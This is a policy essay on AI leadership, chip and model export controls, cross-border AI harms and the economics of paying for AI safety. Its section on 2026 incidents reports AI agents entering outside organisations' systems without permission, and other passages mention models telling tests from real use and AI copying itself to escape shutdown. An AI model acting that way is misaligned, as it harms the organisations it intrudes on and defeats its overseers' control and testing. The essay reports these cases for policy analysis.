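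Resilience works best where the defence doesn't depend on who is attacking. A hospital that has repaired a flaw in its software is safe from anyone who would have used that flaw. Resilience works less well against new kinds of weapons, because countering them may require AI nearly as good as the attacker's. A country that relied on the rideout strategy would still need to stay close to the frontier, but not to be first. Protection against a rival's forces also wouldn't do much about AI that a country's own companies had lost control of.

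### Cutting off models

A leading country can also threaten to withhold its AI. The concessions it can extract this way are worth at most what the other country would lose by switching to the best alternative. If American AI is worth 100 to a country and the best alternative is worth 90, the United States can extract concessions worth at most 10. If the country then invests in its own AI and raises the value of its best alternative to 95, that limit falls to 5.

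In June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two of the best AI models. Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) that this was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for approved users only. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

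Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a way around the model's safeguards. The company had seen this method reveal only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the directive had not gone through a review by other departments. He added that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

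The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* (2026).

The suspension did Europe little economic harm. A week into it, Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and still on sale, and that open alternatives were only months behind. He thought the harm would grow only if the restrictions lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives became much wider.

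The political reaction was much stronger. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Britain's AI minister linked it to technological sovereignty and mentioned his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The shutdown also hurt the United States. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as commercially costly and cites critics who thought it had given Chinese open-source developers valuable time.

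This only partly tested bargaining power, because the American government didn't ask other governments for anything in return. It is better evidence of how little a country loses when it has close substitutes, and of how quickly a cutoff makes customers want more of them. Shamir notes that allies also have leverage, because American AI companies depend on them for components, talent and revenue.

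### Cutting off chips

Chips give the United States more bargaining power than models do, because the alternatives to American chips are worse. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote in *AI and Geopolitics* that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control, since computing power was widely available. That is still true of small models.

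On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting American chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar computing power, so the limit is well below what even an economical developer needed then.

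The rule can also apply to chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, its operator needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final user is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

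The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently for anyone to have measured its impact on Chinese AI. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts harm to Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The rule may have a gap, since its limit applies to one data centre or a linked group. A company could stay under the limit at each of several unrelated centres, although using them together to train one model would probably count as linking them.

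The rule came out as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts thought the new curbs could test the two countries' fragile détente. The United States can use its control of chips to lengthen its lead or to buy concessions, including on safety, but the two uses conflict. If China believes that the United States will never relax the controls, it has a strong reason to build its own chips instead of offering anything for their removal.

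Control of chips, like Nvidia's profits, is only partly a gain from leading in AI, because most of that control would remain even if an allied country built the best models.

### Time for safety

If the follower keeps going at the same speed, a leader that is seven months ahead and stops completely loses its lead after seven months. If the leader continues at half speed, it stays ahead for 14 months. Either period could be longer, because Chinese companies would have less American work to learn from.

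But if a country uses four months of a seven-month lead for testing, only three remain as protection against its rival. It can use the time for safety and still keep its full lead only if the rival slows down too. Amodei can ask for both a large lead and slower progress at the frontier because he is willing to give up some of the lead to slow down. Qian found that Washington's working assumption was that a larger lead is always better. A government that believes this will never think it has any months to spare for safety.

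Trying to stay ahead can also use up the time a lead is supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Legislation and public debate can't speed up to match. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may soon be able to use them as assistants, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. This is a good reason to keep building better models, but a weak one for rushing to the next model before anyone understands the current one.

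American companies compete with each other as well as with China, so a national lead of seven months doesn't give any one company a seven-month lead over its competitors. While two of Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June, its customers could switch to OpenAI's. The country lost much less than Anthropic did, because the outage lasted less than a tenth of the national lead and didn't stop all the research behind the models. A government that got every leading American company to slow down together could therefore use far more of the lead for safety than one company could alone.

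## AI harms that cross borders and the shared interest in preventing them

Careful testing of models at home protects a leading country only from AI built there. If the gravest harms cross borders, as the third premise of the case for coordination holds, its people are also at risk from models that others build, steal or misuse. The evidence for this premise is much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

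The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Sorting the harms by how they cross borders is more useful for governments deciding whether to act together.

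### How the harms travel

Cyberattacks can cross borders through software used in many countries. In 2017, malicious code called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A US government estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya didn't use AI, but criminals now use general-purpose AI in their attacks because it can write harmful code and find software flaws, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release, carried by AAP.

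Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, though they have less and less time to repair them. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true change is much smaller, a hospital that updates its software once a month is vulnerable wherever it is.

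Disease from a biological attack would cross borders with infected people. Covid-19 had reached 114 countries when the World Health Organization called it a pandemic in March 2020, ten weeks after the first reports from China. In 2025, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to AAP. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk, since anyone making such a weapon still faces practical obstacles.

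Loss of control could cross borders in two ways. AI agents have already done things on foreign websites that their operators never intended. Far more seriously, an AI system that its operators could not switch off might copy itself to computers in other countries. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss behaviour that would appear after release. Companies have released considerably stronger models since the report was published in February 2026, so its assessment of current systems is already somewhat out of date.

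An accident with a military system can harm people in another country directly, or lead another state to react. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery, a largely automated air-defence system, mistook a British aircraft for an incoming missile and killed its two crew. Britain was an ally and knew it was an accident, but a rival might have fired back. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI that speeds up military decisions could leave people like Petrov less time to think. None of the three risk categories in the International AI Safety Report is specifically about military accidents. The evidence for this risk comes mostly from history rather than from tests of current AI.

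The spread of dangerous models makes the other harms possible in more places. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall it once its developer has published it or a thief has taken it. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary from a London think tank, 23 percent of the best-performing AI tools used in biology have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools is therefore both potentially dangerous and free for anyone to run. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. But these figures don't show whether anyone has misused the tools, and many scientific tools are of little use to people without training.

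General-purpose models also spread quickly. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard that exists only in the leader's own products protects the world for about that long.

### Three incidents in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents from American companies entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The known harm was unauthorised access, repair work and lost trust, and none of the incidents was a catastrophe.

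On 18 June, an AI agent researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test entered an Australian health statistics portal. The direct victim was Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

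OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it occurred, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It took another month to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Marles had met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

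The notice was an email to an address for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. The prime minister's office heard about it on the ninth day. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 14 weeks after it happened. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Australian agencies added to it.

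Australian taxpayers paid for the repairs, a taskforce and an urgent review. OpenAI paid for its own investigation and will probably face no penalty, according to HeadTopics. The Australian Federal Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a new regulator will be able to test models and impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government will also consider making it a crime to develop a model that does harm if the developer failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government plans to introduce the legislation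 in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to tell anyone.

In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models for developers around the world. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. An OpenAI engineer said at a conference that staff had not realised what had happened until Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Members of Congress asked for the full records and warned of possible consequences for American national security in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,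 published by Rep. Casar's office (2026).

OpenAI used 3 million hours of AI chip time and searched more than 7 billion logs in its investigation. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) valued the computing at between $4 million and $15 million, which excludes OpenAI's staff time and Hugging Face's spending on repairs. Both companies are American, so the case is cross-border only through Hugging Face's foreign users. But it led OpenAI to search its records for other misbehaviour, which uncovered the Australian breach.

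According to Sibenco, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, after getting unintended internet access. The Philadelphia Inquirer traces all three cases to a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which says it has fixed the problem and is developing new standards for safe testing. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests went back to April, so the public did not hear of the earliest ones for at least three months. The three organisations paid to check and repair their own systems, unless Anthropic or Irregular compensated them.

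The public record may be incomplete. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had also hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

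Disclosure can be much faster. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliament that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, compared with about 12 weeks in the Medicare case.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI built in one country can harm people in another, and that the victims may depend on a foreign company to tell them about the harm. They are weak evidence about catastrophes, because each one harmed a particular organisation, which had its own reasons to improve its security and could in principle claim damages. A pandemic would hurt people everywhere, and each country would hope that another would pay to prevent it.

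### Who would pay for a safeguard

Paul Samuelson (1954), in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. When someone buys bread, only one household eats it, so the buyer compares the price with that household's benefit. One unit of a public good benefits everyone at once, so the benefits have to be added up. For *n* countries, Samuelson's condition is

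*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

where *MB*₁ is what one more unit is worth to country 1 (its marginal benefit) and *MC* is what that unit costs (the marginal cost). Countries should keep buying until the sum of their marginal benefits has fallen to the marginal cost. A country that acts alone stops when its own marginal benefit has fallen that far, which happens sooner.

Suppose a centre for testing dangerous models costs 60 and is worth 50 to country A, 30 to B and 20 to C. None of them will pay for it alone, but its combined benefit is 100, so together they would gain 40. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, A would pay 30, B 18 and C 12, and every country would gain. But if C refuses, A and B would still gain 20 by paying for everything, and C would get its benefit of 20 for nothing. C therefore has a reason to refuse, or to claim that the centre is worth very little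 to it. Samuelson also noticed this problem. It is worse for AI because nobody knows the true benefits, so nobody can show that a country is understating its own.

If the centre were worth 70 to A, A would pay for it alone and come out 10 ahead. Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group *privileged* if at least one member values the good enough to provide it without help. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser (1966) applied the idea to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They found that in 1964 the larger members tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence. They argued that larger countries have more to protect, so they keep spending after the small ones have stopped.

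A privileged group can still end up with too little. Suppose the countries can build several centres at 60 each, and each extra one is worth less than the one before:

| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First centre | 70 | 42 | 28 | 140 |
| Second centre | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Third centre | 35 | 21 | 14 | 70 |
| Fourth centre | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |

A builds one centre and stops, because a second is worth only 50 to it. Under Samuelson's condition, the three countries should build three between them, since the third is worth 70 in total and the fourth only 50. One centre leaves the countries 80 better off in total, and three would leave them 130 better off. Although A's centre is useful, the failure to cooperate therefore leaves them 50 worse off than they could be.

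The United States is the country most likely to be A. It has about a quarter of world output, so it would lose more money than any other country in a worldwide disaster. But it has only about 4 percent of the world's people, so an American government that counts only its own citizens leaves out most of the lives a safeguard would protect.

### How contributions add up

In the example, it makes no difference who builds a centre, but for other public goods it matters a great deal. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined an island where each resident builds a sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest contribution. But when several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best effort counts, because one hit is enough.

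Suppose three countries make efforts of 8, 5 and 1. The resulting level of safety depends on how the efforts combine:

| | Sum of efforts | Weakest effort | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts of 8, 5 and 1 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| The strongest country adds 4 | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| The weakest country adds 2 | 16 | 3 | 8 |

Extra effort by the strongest country achieves nothing when the weakest link decides the result. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied these ideas to relations between states, including goods that depend on mutual restraint, which states supply by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. For these goods, one country's restraint can't make up for another's lack of it.

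AI safety includes goods of all these kinds:

| Task | What matters most | Can a leader supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Securing dangerous models | The weakest link | Only while nobody else has such models |
| Safety research | The best single effort | Yes, but others must use the results |
| Monitoring | The total effort | Partly |
| Slowing the frontier | Mutual restraint | Only briefly |

#### Securing dangerous models

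A model that could help make a biological weapon endangers everyone if it leaks, whichever country it leaks from. Suppose three countries have such models, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of letting one leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 14 percent a year. If the leading country makes its own models perfectly secure, the chance is still almost 10 percent. If only the leading country has such a model, perfect security removes the whole risk. The leader can therefore prevent leaks alone while its lead lasts, currently about seven months, but after that it also depends on other countries' security.

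The United States can also pay others to improve their security. In the 1990s it helped pay to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, when Russia was short of money. China doesn't need American money to secure its models, and American officials may not want Chinese models to be harder to spy on. The United States could probably offer this kind of help more easily to allies.

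#### Safety research

A breakthrough in safety research could protect people everywhere, whoever makes it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended. The country leading in AI is well placed to do this work because its researchers can study the most advanced models first.

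A safety method protects people only where developers use it. If it makes models slower or more expensive, a developer trying to catch up may ignore it, and safety again depends on the least careful developer. Research that reduces these drawbacks could therefore be worth more to the leading country than research that makes the method slightly more effective.

#### Monitoring

Each country's monitoring mostly adds to the protection of the others, because anyone who detects a problem can warn everyone else. If three countries each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a new kind of attack on its first day, the chance that at least one of them does is 87.5 percent. In the somewhat similar 2026 incidents, Hugging Face detected one attack, and its disclosure led OpenAI to find another on the other side of the world.

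Blomquist and colleagues classify monitoring as a weakest-link problem instead, because unsafe development in one unwatched country could endanger all of them. They are right about secret or careless development, but the sum better describes incident reports and warnings. A leading country can do much of this reporting and warning alone, since its companies hold the records of what their agents do. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks before anyone there noticed it. American monitoring would reveal far less about what Chinese companies were doing in their own laboratories.

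#### Slowing the frontier

A leading country can slow frontier AI development on its own only until the follower catches up. After that, the follower determines how fast the frontier advances. Unlike the other tasks, slowing down also requires the leader to give up part of its lead. Whether the follower would hold back too depends on the incentives the two countries face.

### What this means for a leading country

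Of these four tasks, only slowing frontier AI development clearly conflicts with keeping the lead. Better security helps preserve the lead, because a rival that can't steal a model has to build its own. Monitoring and security take money and researchers' time, but a leading country can do a good deal of both without losing its position. Weighing the gain from leading against the loss from failed coordination therefore matters most when deciding how fast to develop AI.

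The leader can also prevent a good deal of harm to foreigners without any treaty. American companies built the agents in all the 2026 incidents described here, so American rules on testing and disclosure could have made those incidents less likely or shortened the delays. But American politicians have less reason to act when the victims are abroad. The letter from Congress about Hugging Face stressed American national security, and the breach in Australia did not harm most Americans. This is the externality problem from the earlier example, in which a government skips a test because most of the harm would fall elsewhere.

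Countries that build no leading models can act on these risks themselves. Australia can require reports from any company that wants to do business there, whatever American law requires. If those reports reveal a flaw in a model used worldwide, other countries will benefit too. But the requirement gives Australia little power over a developer that does no business there.

### AI safety as a global public good

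Blomquist and colleagues, who work at institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and two Chinese universities, ask whether it helps to treat AI safety as a global public good. They don't recommend particular policies. They distinguish the good itself, a low risk of catastrophe, from the means of providing it. The low risk benefits everyone, and no country can be excluded from it. But computing power, skilled researchers and some testing tools are scarce, and those who have them can withhold them. A country can therefore benefit from safer AI while refusing to share the resources that make it safer.

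Companies would provide too little safety if left alone, because a developer pays the full cost of a precaution while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Governments are also tempted to spend too little on safety, and rivalry makes this worse, because each may fear that a rival will cut safety spending and put the money into weapons. Blomquist and colleagues think that a great power might still provide some safety in its own interest, as in Olson's privileged group, for example by setting and enforcing standards. They warn that if several great powers act separately, their decisions could speed up the race and undo part of the benefit.

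#### Safety work can advance capabilities

Blomquist and colleagues consider the objection that work on safety often makes AI more capable as well. Tools for understanding what happens inside a model help researchers find dangerous behaviour, but also help them build a better model. Similarly, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

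A country that leads in AI has a reason to keep safety research secret when sharing it would also help rivals catch up. Suppose that sharing a method would prevent expected harm of 4 to the leader and 9 to other countries, but would also help a rival catch up, which the leader counts as a loss of 6. Sharing would leave the leader 2 worse off, so it keeps the method secret, and the other countries bear the expected harm of 9 that sharing would have prevented. A government that cares more about staying ahead will keep more safety research secret.

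The objection doesn't apply equally to all safety work. Blomquist and colleagues list several kinds that a country can share without giving away much, including incident-response plans, documentation standards, access controls and ways of shutting a system down. Research on making AI follow people's intentions, or on using AI to supervise other AI, is harder to separate from capabilities. For sensitive methods, they suggest using trusted intermediaries or sharing only some of the details. A further risk is "safety-washing", in which a company describes ordinary improvements to its models as safety work. Agreements to share research would have to specify what counts as safety work, or companies and governments could get credit for work that speeds up the AI race.

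#### Shared responsibility can blur the developers' own

The other main objection is that treating safety as everyone's concern may make it easier for a few companies and governments to avoid blame for risks they create. Companies might also invest less in safety research if they expected to pay for it and then give away the results.

In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI had the records, controlled the tests and could have prevented the Medicare breach far more easily than Services Australia could. An international fund for repairing government websites would have made foreign taxpayers pay for a problem that OpenAI was best placed to prevent.

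Taxpayers don't have to pay for safety just because it is a public good. Samuelson's condition determines how much of the good is worth having, but who should pay is a separate decision. Clean air is a public good, and governments often get more of it by making polluters pay. A government could do the same with AI by making developers liable for harm or requiring precautions before release. Liability works best for harms like those of 2026, which were small compared with what the companies could afford. It would work badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. Rules that apply before the harm and public money for defences such as vaccines are more useful in that case.

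Poorer countries also worry that strict safety requirements could delay their access to AI, even though they build few advanced models and so create little of the risk. Similar fears in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. Applied to AI, the principle would put most of the cost on the countries where companies develop frontier models. Those are mainly the United States and China, so this arrangement would also be the simplest to negotiate if the two could agree on how to divide the cost.

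Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, since nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed partly that way. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the United States improved its rules, which later influenced international standards. Australia's reporting rules could spread in a similar way. But the accidents that shaped those earlier rules were small enough for people to learn from them and try again. Blomquist and colleagues warn that adding safeguards and coordinating a response will be much harder after companies have deployed powerful models.

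## Comparing the gain from leading with the cost of failed coordination

A country that slows frontier AI development gives up part of its lead. The fourth premise of the case for coordination is that the country's people can expect to lose more from failed coordination than they gain from leading. Whether they should accept a smaller lead depends on this premise.

### The break-even risk

For one person in the leading country, racing pays if

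*p* × *G* > *r* × *L*

where *p* is how much racing raises the chance that the country leads, *G* is what the person gains if it does, *r* is how much racing raises the person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and *L* is the value of the life lost. Both *p* and *r* are differences between racing and some alternative.

*G* and *L* must both be in dollars to be compared. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Such figures reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

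Suppose an American consumes $60,000 a year and has 40 years left to live. Suppose also that racing makes the difference between certainly leading and certainly following, so *p* is 1, and that leading raises consumption by 10 percent. The gain is $6,000 a year for 40 years, or $240,000. Dividing that by $10 million gives a break-even risk of 2.4 percent, so racing benefits the person on balance if it adds less than that to their chance of dying. If a typical household gets only a fifth of the average gain, because most of it goes to shareholders, *G* is $48,000 and the break-even risk is about 0.5 percent.

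The 10 percent is generous. In the high case of the IMF economists' model, all of AI's effects together add 5.4 percent to American output after ten years, and the country would get most of that as a follower. The example also counts a dollar in 40 years as equal to a dollar today, although the $10 million is a value in today's money. This table shows the break-even risk, in percent, for other assumptions:

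| Gain from leading | No discounting | Discounted at 3 percent a year | Discounted at 7 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of consumption | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 percent | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 percent | 12.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

The top row also applies to a household that gets a fifth of a 10 percent gain. The size of the gain matters much more than the discount rate, and economists know much less about it.

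### Holding back together or alone

The answer also depends on what the country would do instead of racing. If both leading countries slow down in proportion, the leader probably keeps its lead, so *p* is small, and the risk falls for everyone. If only one country slows down, it may lose the lead while its rival still builds the same dangerous systems a few months later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

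Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance of leading by 10 percentage points compared with mutual restraint and by 60 points compared with holding back alone. Suppose also that mutual restraint would cut each person's chance of dying by 1 point, and restraint by one country by only 0.2 points. With the average gain of $240,000, the comparison is:

| Alternative to racing | Expected gain from racing | Expected loss from racing |
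|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | $24,000 | $100,000 |
| Only this country holds back | $144,000 | $20,000 |

The country should prefer mutual restraint to racing, and racing to holding back alone. For a household that gets a fifth of the gain, the second row becomes $28,800 against $20,000, so even that household does slightly better when its country races than when its country holds back alone. The fourth premise is therefore far easier to defend as a claim about an agreement both countries keep than as a reason for one country to stop.

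### Why extra wealth justifies little risk

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the faster growth AI might bring. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

The 2023 working paper begins with a simple model in which AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the added growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. This holds until a year of life is worth ten times average consumption, since 10 percent growth divided by 1 percent risk is ten. Jones puts average consumption at $40,000, and a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times as much, which is below that threshold.

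Jones measures wellbeing with *utility*, a number for how good a life is at each level of consumption. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent total risk of extinction.

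The difference arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is 2. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and cannot exceed 7 however rich people become. Death reduces it to 0. A gamble on unlimited wealth therefore risks 6 to gain at most 1. On the same assumption, the 12 percent in the earlier table, for a 50 percent gain without discounting, would fall to about 7 percent.

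The level of risk matters just as much. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the ratio of growth to risk falls to five. That is below six, so society should not use the AI at all, even when γ is 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

A second model has a single risk of extinction when society adopts AI, followed by growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Jones also considers a *singularity*, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and a case in which AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking, in percent:

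| | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Singularity | 93.4 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 percent growth, death rate halved | 57.2 | 29.0 | 26.5 |
| Singularity, death rate halved | 95.1 | 30.4 | 26.9 |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. The limit would be 14.3 percent if people could never get richer without AI, but ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring much of the same benefit, and this halves the limit. Jones thinks values of γ above 1 are more plausible, partly because at 1 or below, any chance of survival would justify gambling on a singularity.

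These models measure the gain from having advanced AI at all, which is larger than the gain from leading in it. Suppose γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10 percent a year if a country leads but to 9 percent if it follows. After 40 years the leader is about 50 percent richer than if it had followed. Yet with these growth rates, Jones's formula gives a largest acceptable risk of only 0.2 percent for leading rather than following, compared with 4.9 percent for having AI at all. The difference is small because even a follower would by then be so rich that extra income would add little to its welfare.

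### Longer lives and the cost of delay

In Jones's model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than extra consumption does. When γ is 2, halving the death rate raises it from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, and a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe.

If advanced AI would halve the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, delaying it by a year would add half a percentage point to each person's risk of dying. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to about 30 million additional deaths. Counting lives alone, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of dying in a catastrophe by more than half a percentage point.

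That is probably too high. New treatments need trials, factories and doctors, so death rates would not halve as soon as a model came out. Researchers could also keep using existing models to develop drugs during a pause on building stronger ones. And most ordinary deaths come late in life. If preventing one adds ten years of life on average, while a catastrophe takes 40 years from each victim, the break-even reduction for a one-year pause falls from 0.5 percentage points to about 0.13.

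The lives lost to delay are an argument against slowing down, whichever country leads. They count as a gain from leading only if followers get the cures later or never. If followers had to wait seven months, leading would reduce each person's risk of death in the leading country by about 0.3 percentage points. That is comparable to the break-even risk for a typical household's share of the income, so early access to medicine could matter as much to that household as the income.

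Placing more weight on future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the singularity case with γ at 2, Jones finds that a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too.

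Jones's calculations also leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. An online extension of the work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, estimates how long society should pause first. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had failed to find the best answer in some cases, where a pause was optimal after all. Jones also points out that his method treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

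### Paying to lower the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was about 0.3 percent.

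In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can at most halve it, and the danger comes after ten years. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

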